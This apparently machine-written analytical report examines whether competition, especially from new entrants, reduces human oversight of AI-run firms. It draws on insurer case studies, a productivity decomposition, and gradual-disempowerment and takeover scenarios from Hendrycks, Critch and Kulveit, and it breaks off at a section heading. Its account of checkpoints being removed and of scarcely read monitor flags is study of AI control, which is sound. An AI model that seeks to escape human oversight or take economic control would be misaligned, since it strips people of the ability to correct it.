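# Whether competition from new firms removes human oversight from AI-run firms

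## What human oversight means in a firm run by AI, and how competition can change it

An AI-run firm is one in which AI systems make most of the operating decisions, such as which claims to pay, what price to quote and which orders to place. People may still own the firm, set its direction and review its work. The amount of review ranges from firms where an employee approves everything the AI proposes to firms where most decisions take effect before anyone has read them.

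If new firms started with few human checks and took business from established firms that have many, human oversight would shrink across the industry, even if no firm intended it. Whether this happens depends on costs, liability, regulation and how fast new firms grow. To test the idea, researchers would need to measure human oversight and separate new firms' effect on the industry's average level of oversight from that of established firms.

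Firms run entirely by AI are still mostly hypothetical. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that the last of OpenAI's five stages of AI development is AI that can do the work of a whole organization. They expect that, for now, a person will usually make the final decision in a chain of people and AI systems, but they don't think this is inevitable. Parts of firms have already moved further, for example in handling insurance claims.

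### An insurer whose AI settles claims

Lemonade is an American insurer that sells renters, home, pet, car and life cover. It describes itself as rebuilding insurance "from the ground up on a digital substrate", which makes it close to an AI-native firm, meaning one built around AI from its founding rather than one that added AI to existing operations. According to Lemonade's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, for 2025, a bot called AI Jim takes a customer's first report of a loss by chat, without human help 96% of the time. At the end of 2025, roughly 55% of claims were automated and processed from start to finish instantly or almost instantly. The bot sends a claim to a human expert when it lacks the authority to settle the claim or has found something of concern.

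That hand-over is a human checkpoint, a point where a person must approve an AI's decision before it takes effect, or where a person reviews the decision and can reverse it. A firm's oversight level is the share of its decisions that go through a human checkpoint. Lemonade's oversight level for claims would be about 45% if its staff reviewed none of the automated claims, and about 50% if they reviewed one in ten.

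The oversight level depends on what counts as a decision. In July 2025 Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, launched a system in Australia called Project Nemo to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven AI agents that share the work. One plans the workflow and another handles data security. Others check the customer's cover, match the claim against the weather, look for fraud and work out the payment. The last agent writes a summary, which a human claims handler reads before deciding whether to pay. The claim reaches this final review less than five minutes after it is filed. The oversight level is 100% if the claim counts as the decision, but if each agent's finding counts as one, a person has examined those decisions only through a summary. Counting claims is more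 useful because the payment or refusal is what reaches the customer, but it doesn't show how much of the judgment the software has already done.

Allianz also shows that one firm can have several levels of oversight at once. *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that Allianz's German pet insurance fully automated 49.7% of claims in 2025 and that uncertain cases go to human experts. The company's overall level of oversight is an average across its product lines, so it can fall when the more automated lines grow faster than the others, even if no line changes its rules.

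### Approving each decision, monitoring, and reviewing later

"Human oversight" covers very different ways of involving people. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes three. In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person must approve each decision before anyone acts on it. In human-on-the-loop oversight, a person watches the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. In human-in-command oversight, people shape how the firm uses the system and evaluate the results over time.

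Suppose an insurer uses AI to settle 1,000 claims a day. While a claims handler has to approve each one, the oversight level is 100%. The insurer then moves to monitoring. Two supervisors watch a screen, open 50 claims a day that look odd, and can overturn any of them or halt the system. The level is now 5%. Later the insurer removes the supervisors too. Its managers set targets for errors and costs, and each month an auditor checks 200 of the 30,000 claims and corrects the wrong ones, so the level is below 1%. At every stage the insurer could truthfully tell its customers that people oversee its AI.

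Such a change is easy to miss because the same term can describe different kinds of oversight. When Allianz introduced Project Nemo, it used "human-in-the-loop" for a system in which professionals confirm every outcome, and a company executive said that "payout decisions are never automated". In Allianz's March 2026 statement of AI principles, the phrase means that designated people monitor an AI system's use and can intervene or correct outcomes, which AI Forum New Zealand would call "on-the-loop". The March account of the Australian system says that experienced handlers receive potential rejections and that managers use dashboards to compare the AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes, but it does not repeat the promise about payouts. Allianz may have loosened human oversight, or it may have changed only the wording.

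The timing of human review also matters. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces data protection rules within the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as at least one person monitoring the system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The EDPS considers oversight of a running system the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect. An insurer can reopen a wrongly refused claim a month later and pay it, but the customer has gone a month without the money. Recovering a payment to a fraudster is harder. The oversight level gives equal weight to review before and after an output takes effect, so it overstates the protection in a firm that does most of its checking afterwards.

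A human reviewer may also add nothing to a decision. EDPS distinguishes meaningful oversight, which improves decisions, from symbolic oversight, and argues that a decision is still in effect automated if the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. Radiologists showed the same habit in a 2023 experiment that EDPS cites. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

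Other reviewers see a problem but lack the authority to act on it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardize school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Under the definition above, the Durham officers' work was a human checkpoint because they could overrule the tool, but the advisory group's work was not. An oversight level is therefore better read as the maximum amount of effective oversight, since the actual amount may be lower.

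Lemonade and Allianz both let the AI settle the cases in which it has high confidence and send the rest to people. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which a rule of this kind came close to the best possible division of labour. As the AI becomes confident about more cases, fewer reach a person, so oversight gradually declines without anyone deciding to reduce it. Hadfield and Koh leave open how much efficiency a firm loses by keeping people involved anyway, and much of the disagreement about competition depends on that question.

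### Two ways for an industry's average to fall

An industry's oversight level is the average of its firms' levels, weighted by market share. This average can change through adaptation, which means existing firms change what they do, for example by removing checkpoints. It can also change through selection, which means firms grow, shrink, enter or close. Selection can lower the average even if every existing firm keeps all its checkpoints, because business can move to firms that have fewer. Much of the argument concerns entrants, which are firms new to an industry, and their effect on incumbents, the firms already established in it.

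When oversight falls through adaptation, someone at an existing firm has decided to remove a check, and a board, a union or a large customer could have pressed for a different decision. Selection requires no such decision, so even if every existing firm kept a public pledge to retain its human checkpoints, average oversight would still fall as customers left for firms that never signed. The speed of the fall would depend on the growth advantage, which is the difference in yearly growth rate between firms with few human checkpoints and firms with many.

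An industry's productivity can rise because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones. The economists Melitz and Polanec observe that studies across many countries and industries have consistently found such replacement to be an important driver of productivity change. The level of human oversight in an industry might likewise change because some firms replace others, not only because firms change their own practices.

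### The decomposition

Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, give a formula that splits the change in an industry's productivity into five terms. They wrote it for factories and workshops, and later applied it to American shops in *The Link Between Aggregate and Micro Productivity Growth* (2002). This report applies the formula to oversight levels, which they did not propose, but the arithmetic holds for any average weighted by market share.

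Write $h_{it}$ for the oversight level of firm $i$ in year $t$, and $s_{it}$ for its market share. The industry's oversight level is

$$H_t = \sum_i s_{it}\,h_{it}$$

Let $C$ be the firms that continue from one date to the next, $N$ the firms that enter and $X$ the firms that exit, and let $\Delta$ stand for the change between the two dates. Then

$$\Delta H_t = \sum_{i \in C} s_{i,t-1}\,\Delta h_{it} + \sum_{i \in C} (h_{i,t-1} - H_{t-1})\,\Delta s_{it} + \sum_{i \in C} \Delta h_{it}\,\Delta s_{it} + \sum_{i \in N} s_{it}\,(h_{it} - H_{t-1}) - \sum_{i \in X} s_{i,t-1}\,(h_{i,t-1} - H_{t-1})$$

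In order, the terms are:

- **Within.** Each continuing firm's change in its own oversight level, weighted by the market share it started with. This is adaptation.
- **Between.** Each continuing firm's gain or loss of market share, multiplied by the gap between its initial level and the industry's. A firm that checks less than average and grows pulls the industry's level down.
- **Cross.** Changes in level multiplied by changes in share. The term is negative when the firms that cut their checks are also the ones that grow.
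- **Entry.** Each entrant's share, multiplied by the gap between its level and the industry's initial level.
- **Exit.** The same calculation for firms that close, with the sign reversed, so that the loss of a firm that checked more than average lowers the industry's level.

The between, entry and exit terms measure selection. Entry and exit together make up net entry, the part of the change that comes from new units replacing closed ones. The cross term reflects both selection and adaptation, so researchers have to state how they classify it.

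Imagine an industry with three firms. Firm C closes, an entrant called D takes over its customers, and firm A cuts its checks.

| Firm | Market share before | Decisions checked before | Market share after | Decisions checked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C | 20% | 50% | closed | closed |
| D | not yet founded | not yet founded | 20% | 10% |
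| Industry | 100% | 42% | 100% | 29% |

The industry's oversight level has fallen by 13 points. Firm A had half the market and cut its level by 10 points, which accounts for 5 points of the fall. The entrant accounts for another 6.4, because it has 20% of the market and its level is 32 points below the old average of 42%. The exit of C accounts for the remaining 1.6, because C had 20% of the market and its level was 8 points above that average. A and B kept their market shares, so the between and cross terms are zero. Adaptation therefore accounts for 5 points of the fall, and selection, through entry and exit, accounts for 8.

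Those two terms matter if the entrant also wins customers from A. If D ends up with 30% of the market and A with 40%, and everything else stays as before, the industry's level falls by 15 points, to 27%. The within term still accounts for 5 points of the fall and the exit term for 1.6, while the entry term rises to 9.6. The between term offsets 0.2 points, because A checked slightly less than average and lost market share. The cross term offsets another 1 point, because A cut its checking while losing share.

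### What the accounting leaves open

This arithmetic doesn't identify causes. Firm A may have cut its checks because D was undercutting it, in which case the 5 points of adaptation are as much a result of entry as the other 8. Or A may have bought a better AI system and would have made the same cut without a new entrant. The selection terms are similarly ambiguous. C may have closed because of a bad year for storms, and D may have won C's customers with a good app, with the number of human checkpoints playing no part in either event. The average would fall by the same amount, but we would have no reason to expect it to keep falling. In their retail paper, Foster and colleagues call the decomposition interesting but "only the first step", and then examine what lies behind each term.

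They also expect the within term to dominate if a new technology spreads because all firms adopt it, and net entry to dominate if the technology can come in only with new establishments. For oversight, a large net-entry term would suggest that incumbents find it hard to operate with few checkpoints, or are unwilling to.

The split also depends on the method. In their 2001 chapter, Foster and colleagues offer a second version of the formula that measures against averages of the starting and finishing values and is less sensitive to errors in the data. In the first example above, it attributes 5.1 points to entry and 2.9 to exit, where the main formula gives 6.4 and 1.6. Net entry is 8 points either way. In the example where A loses customers, the two versions also give different figures for net entry, 11.2 points and 10.45. Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition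 with Entry and Exit*, argue that other decompositions of this kind give biased figures for entry and exit, and propose one of their own. Across the studies of total productivity that Foster and colleagues compared, the within term's share of growth ranged from 23% to 100%, and method was one of several reasons for the spread.

The measured effect of entry depends heavily on the time between the two dates. In American manufacturing, plants opened within the past year accounted for about 1% of employment, while plants opened within the past ten years accounted for about 26%. A study that compared oversight levels in one year with the next would find almost no effect of entry, even if the effect over a decade were strong.

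The measured role of new entrants also depends on whether a study counts firms or individual workplaces. If an established insurer closes a claims office full of people and opens an AI-run one with few checkpoints, the change counts as net entry in data on offices but as adaptation by an incumbent in data on firms. The firm-level classification is the right one for judging whether new companies are driving the change, but many of the productivity studies count single plants or shops.

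### What firms report about their own checks

To apply the formula, a researcher would need each firm's oversight level and market share at two dates. No published dataset yet measures oversight levels by firm, and surveys are the closest substitute. In March 2025, McKinsey's *The state of AI* reported that 27% of respondents at organizations using generative AI said employees review all of its output before use. A similar share said that people check 20% of it or less. If firms within one industry differ as much as the whole sample does, the spread is wide enough that selection could change the average level of oversight. Part of the spread comes from differences between industries, since respondents in business, legal and other professional services were much more likely to say that people review everything.

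In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that 55% of their AI use cases involved some automated decision-making and that 24% of those were semi-autonomous. These percentages do not measure how much human oversight there is, because a use case may cover ten decisions a year or ten million. The two regulators opened a new survey in 2026 that also asks about AI agents, with results due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026). For now, the evidence on whether competition lowers oversight is indirect. It comes from how new firms spread earlier technologies, figures on which firms use AI, and what happens to firms whose unchecked systems go wrong.

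## The argument that new entrants will compete human checkpoints away

The prediction that competition will remove human checkpoints from firms comes mainly from researchers who worry about large-scale risks from AI. One of the clearest versions is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover by machines. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at deciding on investments, supply chains and how a firm uses its resources. A firm that kept strict human oversight would then be at a "significant competitive disadvantage" against firms willing to hand over control, and might become unable to compete at all.

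Kulveit and colleagues describe two further pressures that would help new firms in particular. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so investors have a reason to fund businesses that depend less on people. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and make social security contributions, while using AI systems brings few equivalent costs. This is all a forecast based on what AI may become able to do, not on measured differences between firms.

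*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how a firm might gradually hand control to AI. At first people check the AI's outputs carefully. After months or years without finding anything to correct, managers remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They also give the AI less detailed instructions. For example, a company whose AI has run successful advertising from detailed briefs for a year finds it can just ask for a new campaign based on the old ones. Later it gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that resist these changes lose out to their competitors.

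Hendrycks presents this as a speculative story, but a sensible manager could defend each step in it and still be wrong. If a serious error occurs on average once every three years, about seven years in ten will pass without one, and a check that is well worth its cost will look useless in those years.

Hendrycks's argument uses the three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes. Hendrycks applies them to AI systems, but firms can meet them as well. Firms vary in how many checkpoints they keep, mostly carry their practices over from one year to the next, and grow at different rates.

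### Six premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument as it applies to new firms. Assembled from their writings, it runs as follows:

1. AI becomes good enough that a human check on most decisions costs a firm more than it adds.
2. Firms in the same industry differ in how many human checkpoints they keep.
3. Entrants start with fewer checkpoints than incumbents have.
4. Fewer checkpoints mean lower costs and quicker decisions, and so faster growth.
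5. Incumbents copy the entrants, or they lose their customers and close.
6. The law does not prevent any of this.

If all six premises hold, oversight in an industry falls to the level of its least-checked successful firms. The weaker conclusion that oversight could fall needs fewer premises and no new firms, because incumbents could remove their own checkpoints if human checks became unprofitable and the law allowed it. Entrants matter to the argument because they could lower oversight even if every incumbent preferred to keep its checks.

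### Whether a human check earns its cost

*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal study, treats whether a check costs more than it adds as a question of fact, though partly one about future technology. Company directors may rely on subordinates, human or algorithmic, as long as they have good-faith reasons for confidence in them. As machines outdo people at more tasks, including monitoring, directors have less need to oversee them. On this view, whether anyone can run a competitive firm with no human oversight at all depends on what is technically feasible.

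A check can become unprofitable because the AI makes so few mistakes that a reviewer has almost nothing to catch, or because the mistakes that remain may cost the firm less than finding them would. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the second case in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power grows, but the cost of verifying the result can't fall as fast because it depends on human time and experience. This opens a gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check. They argue that within this gap, it becomes rational for each firm to use AI without verifying its work, because the firm keeps the gains and shares the risks with everyone else.

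Suppose a review costs an insurer $4 a claim and prevents errors that would cost the insurer $3 and its customers $5. The insurer loses $1 on every claim it reviews, even though the review saves the insurer and its customers $8 in total. An insurer that dropped the review would do better than rivals that kept it, but its customers would be worse off. Catalini and colleagues also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because firms that automate junior work stop training the people who would later have the experience to check it.

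If human checks continue to earn firms more than they cost, competition increases oversight, because firms that keep the checks make better decisions for the money and outcompete those that don't. The effect probably varies by type of decision, so an industry could drop human checks on small refunds and keep them on large loans.

### Whether entrants start with fewer checkpoints

The argument's least contested premise is that firms differ in how much human oversight they keep. In McKinsey's survey, some organizations reviewed everything their generative AI produced, while others reviewed a fifth of it or less. If all firms in an industry kept the same checkpoints, competition could not select for firms with fewer of them, and oversight could fall only if firms changed their own rules.

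It is less obvious that the new firms are the ones with few checkpoints. An entrant has no reviewers to dismiss and no old procedures to rewrite, but it also has no record to earn customers' trust. Kulveit and colleagues write about companies in general, while the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes about founding them. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (2026), he goes through the usual reasons for answering no. One is that founders would rather stay in charge and ask an AI for advice. He replies that it takes only one person to wonder why they should create one great business when they could create 100,000 at once. If that person can do it, other founders' preferences hardly matter, because the businesses without human managers will outnumber theirs.

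Byrnes is writing about AI more capable than today's language models. He does not expect an economy of AI-founded companies, because he thinks it more likely that AIs would kill or disempower humanity and then have no use for companies. His point about founders' incentives does not depend on that forecast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers a reason why such firms might multiply quickly. His essay *What fully automated firms will look like* takes up the writer Gwern Branwen's question of why exceptional companies don't clone themselves and take over every market. Branwen's answer is that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. An AI-run firm consists largely of software, so its owner could copy a successful team, or the template for a whole firm, with its skills and working habits intact. Ordinary firms resemble their most successful predecessors only loosely, which slows selection.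 Patel expects selection among automated firms to be faster than ever before, though he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Patel's scenario doesn't clearly favour entrants, however. In its main example, copies of an AI chief executive replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers, and he expects firms in general to become much larger. Once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's advantage lies in its data and intellectual property. Patel notes that General Motors can hire as many Tesla engineers as it likes and still not have Tesla's self-driving model or the millions of hours of driving behind it. In many industries, incumbents hold the data that entrants would need.

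If entrants keep as many checkpoints as incumbents, or can't get started, oversight may still decline, but because established firms reduce it. A rule that applied only to start-ups would then miss most of the decline. If entrants need more checkpoints than incumbents to win trust, their arrival would raise the average number of checkpoints per firm. Researchers could settle this by comparing the checkpoints of new and old firms in the same line of business.

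### Growth, imitation and the law

A firm with lower costs does not automatically grow. An entrant might cut its costs by 5% by skipping human review and keep the savings as profit, or lower its prices but gain few customers because buyers seldom compare prices. In either case, oversight across the industry would hardly change. Economists could measure how much faster, if at all, firms that skip review grow, as they have done for other differences between firms.

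Incumbents then have to respond. Hendrycks describes how Microsoft's Internet Explorer, once the dominant web browser, lost its users to faster and more secure rivals. Microsoft retired it in 2022 in favour of its other browser, Edge, which runs on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Microsoft stayed in the browser market by copying its competitor. If incumbents also copy entrants by cutting human checkpoints, most of the fall in oversight will appear as changes within existing firms.

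Leading AI developers may already be cutting human review without any push from newcomers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that competition among these companies is driving them to hand over research, and the review of that research, to AI agents. It cites Anthropic figures showing that the company's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50. Pistillo and colleagues infer that people review around 0.0001% of agent activity or less. Staff at these companies still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, so a count of reviewed records exaggerates how much control people have given up. Because the pressure comes from established rivals, this is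 evidence that existing firms copy one another in cutting review, not that new entrants force them to.

Some incumbents could keep their checkpoints and survive by serving customers who will pay for them, as some shops survive on personal service. Oversight across the industry would then stop falling before it reached the entrants' level.

The last premise concerns the law, and it differs from the others because governments can make it false. If legislators require a person to approve certain decisions, and regulators enforce the rule, every firm bears the same cost and no firm gains by dropping the check. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to develop faster than regulators can adapt, and they expect companies that profit from it to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing policy. Byrnes thinks firms could satisfy a ban on AI-run companies by having a human frontman sign the paperwork.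 *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes a similar outcome, in which AI runs a clear majority of new companies and the people in posts reserved for humans increasingly leave their work to AI.

### Why nobody has to want the outcome

The process Hendrycks describes doesn't require malice. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males leave more offspring, so the behaviour spreads without any lion intending to change the species. In a market, a manager can remove a redundant check, a customer can pick the cheaper quote and an investor can back the faster-growing firm, all while still wanting people to stay in control of the economy.

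Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, calls a process of this kind a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who leads.

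His main example is the "production web". In one version of the story, technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job, and companies that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster, so they trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction and manufacturing. Within a few years, most of them have replaced all their human workers. Even their boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them. Eventually, the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

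Critch then retells the story with the steps in a different order. Software engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves, whereas in the original version companies abandoned them for digital currencies. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives each version. If he is right, persuading one company to keep its checkpoints would do little to change the outcome. Critch accepts, though, that competition doesn't always lower standards. He cites policy research that found historical precedents for races to the top and predicts that competition will work differently in different industries. His stories show how checkpoints could disappear if competition rewards speed above all, but they can't show how often competition does that.

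### How trade among automated firms raises the cost of waiting

In the production web scenario, automated companies stop using banks with human managers because waiting for the managers wastes time. A firm that keeps a human checkpoint can therefore lose more business as other firms remove theirs.

Suppose an order passes through five firms in turn. At each one, AI does the work in six minutes and a person takes an hour to approve it, so the order takes five and a half hours. If one firm drops its approval step, the total falls by about 18%, to four and a half hours. Now suppose the other four have already dropped theirs. The order takes an hour and a half, and dropping the last approval would cut that by two thirds. The firm saves one hour in both cases, but in the second its checkpoint causes most of the delay, and its trading partners have a strong reason to find another supplier.

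Pistillo and colleagues apply the same arithmetic inside a single firm. They cite Amdahl's Law, a rule from computing that the slow part of a process limits the gain from speeding up the rest. As a company automates more steps, the remaining human steps take up a larger share of the total time. They quote Anthropic's estimate that waiting for human input takes up around 80% of the time in sessions with its Claude model.

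The effect depends on whether customers care about the delay. An hour's wait matters a great deal in securities trading but very little in building a house, where concrete takes days to set. When a person reviews a decision afterwards, nobody has to wait, so trade among automated firms is a much greater threat to prior approval than to later review.

### A model in which competition leads to too much automation

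*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a related argument mathematically. In the model, $N$ identical firms each have $L$ tasks, and firm $i$ chooses the share $\alpha_i$ of its tasks to give to AI. A task costs $w$ in wages if a worker does it and $c$ if AI does it, so automating it saves $s = w - c$. Some tasks are harder to automate than others, which adds a cost of $\frac{k}{2}L\alpha_i^2$.

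The workers who lose their jobs are also customers. They used to spend a fraction $\lambda$ of their wages on the industry's product, and they recover only a fraction $\eta$ of their lost income through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore takes $\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$ of spending away from the industry. The firms share the industry's revenue equally, so firm $i$'s profit is

$$\pi_i = \Pi_0 + sL\alpha_i - \tfrac{1}{2}kL\alpha_i^2 - \ell L\bar{\alpha}$$

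where $\Pi_0$ is its profit if nobody automates and $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average share of tasks that the firms automate. When a firm automates one more task, it keeps the whole saving $s$ but bears only $\ell/N$ of the lost spending. Its rivals bear the rest. Setting the firm's marginal profit to zero gives the share it will choose, $\alpha^{NE}$. Maximizing the firms' combined profit gives the share that would be best for all of them, $\alpha^{CO}$. As long as both lie between 0 and 1,

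$$\alpha^{NE} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}, \qquad \alpha^{CO} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}, \qquad \alpha^{NE} - \alpha^{CO} = \frac{\ell\,(1 - 1/N)}{k}$$

The gap grows with the number of firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values in which AI costs 30% of the wage, and workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of what they lose. With the wage and $k$ both set to 1, $s$ is 0.7 and $\ell$ is 0.35, which gives the following results.

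| Number of firms | Share of tasks each firm automates | Share that would maximize joint profit | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 0 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% | 17.5 |
| 7 | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Very many | 70% | 35% | 35 |

A firm's best choice in this model doesn't depend on what its rivals do, so it will automate too much even if it foresees the result perfectly. Agreements between firms help only partly. If five of the seven firms formed a coalition and stuck to it, they would each automate 45% of their tasks, still 10 percentage points too many, and each member would gain by breaking the agreement. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to win customers by producing more, and these gains cancel out when all of them do it. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task eliminates the excess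 automation.

They also let new firms enter. Falling profits generally don't drive out enough firms to correct the problem. Suppose an industry has no difficulty in automating ($k = 0$), each firm has four tasks, each automated task saves the firm 0.4 but reduces spending on the industry's product by 0.9, and customers from outside the industry spend 12 in total. Workers spend all their wages on the industry's product, so a firm's profit without automation is its share of the 12. With two firms, each would lose 0.45 in sales for every task it automated, which is more than the 0.4 it would save, so neither automates and each earns 6. With three firms, each loses only 0.3 for every task it automates, so all of them automate everything. Each then earns 2, compared with 4 if none had automated.

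If entry costs 1.5, the third firm enters anyway and the industry automates fully. If entry costs 3, the third firm stays out because it knows that its arrival would trigger automation and it would earn only 2. The threat of automation then protects the two incumbents and their workers from competition. This exception disappears if automation gets gradually harder from task to task. Excess automation then persists whenever entry brings the number of firms above the threshold at which automating is profitable, as it did in over 94% of the eligible cases that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas computed.

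The harm in this model is lost consumer demand. The model has no human checkpoints and no errors for a reviewer to catch, and a real firm could automate every task and still have a person approve the results. The model shows how competition can push all firms into a choice that leaves them worse off, and why new entrants need not correct it. This supports the structure of the argument about oversight, but not the claim that oversight will fall. The model's firms are also identical, so none grows at the expense of another with different practices, and an entrant changes only the number of competitors. All the automation in the model is adaptation, whereas the argument about entrants is mainly about selection.

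The result carries over to oversight only if the harm from unchecked decisions falls mostly on others, as the harm from lost spending does in the model. Catalini and colleagues think it does, because a firm that skips verification keeps the profit and passes on much of the risk. The more of that harm a firm has to pay for, the closer its best choice comes to the best choice for everyone.

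## The argument that competition will leave human checkpoints in place

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that people will stay in control of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They predict that market forces will keep people in charge, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

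Narayanan and Kapoor were not writing about new firms with few checks displacing old ones. Applied to that question, their view supports three claims:

- Selection among firms is slow, so law and habit have time to respond.
- Markets reward profit and not speed, so oversight survives wherever buyers, lenders or partners pay for it.
- Oversight can become cheap enough for firms to drop most checkpoints while their owners keep control.

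They make the claim about cheap oversight roughly as stated. The other two claims are partly reconstructions. They argue that organizations are slow to adopt AI, which is different from saying that firms are slow to replace one another. They also argue that unsafe products fail, which is narrower than saying that lenders and partners will pay for human review.

### Whether law and habit have time to respond

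Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings, workflows and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones where mistakes are dangerous. They once listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as scoring insurance risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Delay gives regulators time to act. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

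This argument doesn't require AI to stay weak. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) accept that evidence is mounting of AI agents working for very long periods with little or no human help. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about how slowly the labour market will change.

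But these delays mostly affect existing organizations. A factory owner with steam engines had to rebuild, while someone building a new factory could design it for electric motors from the start. An AI-native insurer likewise has no claims department to reorganize. In their newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede that criminals can misuse AI without the slow process of organizational adoption. If incumbents adopt AI slowly, new firms may even have a bigger opening.

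Slow growth by the entrants would then protect oversight. Suppose they start with a fiftieth of the incumbents' business, and the incumbents are not growing. The entrants would need about 80 years to catch up if they grew 5% a year, and about 15 years if they grew 30% a year. Legislators would be very unlikely to miss a shift that took 80 years, but they might well miss one that took 15.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich give a different reason to doubt that people will lose control of selection. In *The Selfish Machine?*, they compare AI development to the domestication of animals. They argue that people choose with foresight which systems to copy and can choose docile, obedient ones, so even ruthless market competition need not produce selfish machines. They agree with Hendrycks that there would be a danger if AI systems began to reproduce without human direction.

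Their argument is about AI systems, and it is weaker when applied to firms. An investor choosing which firms to fund is also a kind of breeder, but selects for profit. If checkpoints cost more than they earn, a far-sighted investor will favor firms without them, and the more obedient the AI is, the easier that choice becomes.

The main reply to the claim that selection will be slow is that extra time helps only if people can still use it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that growing reliance on AI can weaken voting and consumer choice, which people would need in order to respond. Hendrycks considers selection certain and only its intensity uncertain, and expects it to be intense if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face strong competition. Incumbents can also cut their own human checks before new firms replace them, so oversight could decline quickly even if selection is slow.

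### Whether anyone will pay for oversight

A checkpoint that slows a firm down can still be profitable if customers pay more, lenders charge less interest or other firms prefer to deal with a company that has one. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped determine which companies succeeded.

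Even so, the example is weak evidence that customers will protect human checkpoints. Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator acted. Waymo runs cars with nobody at the wheel, so the market rewarded safety rather than human approval of each decision.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal study of how to hold AI agents liable, raises the same difficulty. It proposes corporations run by AI systems that share the power to act for the business. An AI that can't tell which other AIs are reliable can either refuse to share any powers or share them cautiously and check its guesses through monitoring and audits. *How to Count AIs* predicts that market selection will weed out corporations that share powers badly, much as it weeds out badly run firms today. Oversight would continue, but AI systems would do most of it.

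A stronger objection is that firms often don't bear the consequences of their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mines. In each case, companies could leave others to bear the consequences of poor safety, and the race ended when regulation stopped them from doing so. They also accept that markets did little to discipline social media companies, because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Some harms from AI decisions will be easy to trace, as with car crashes, but others will be as hard to trace as those from social media.

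*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that competition is already driving a race to the bottom on catastrophic risk among the leading AI developers. It recommends requiring them to carry insurance, so that insurers would demand minimum precautions. If legislators have to compel firms to buy this insurance, the market is not creating the demand for precautions by itself.

### A model of when prices can contain rogue machines

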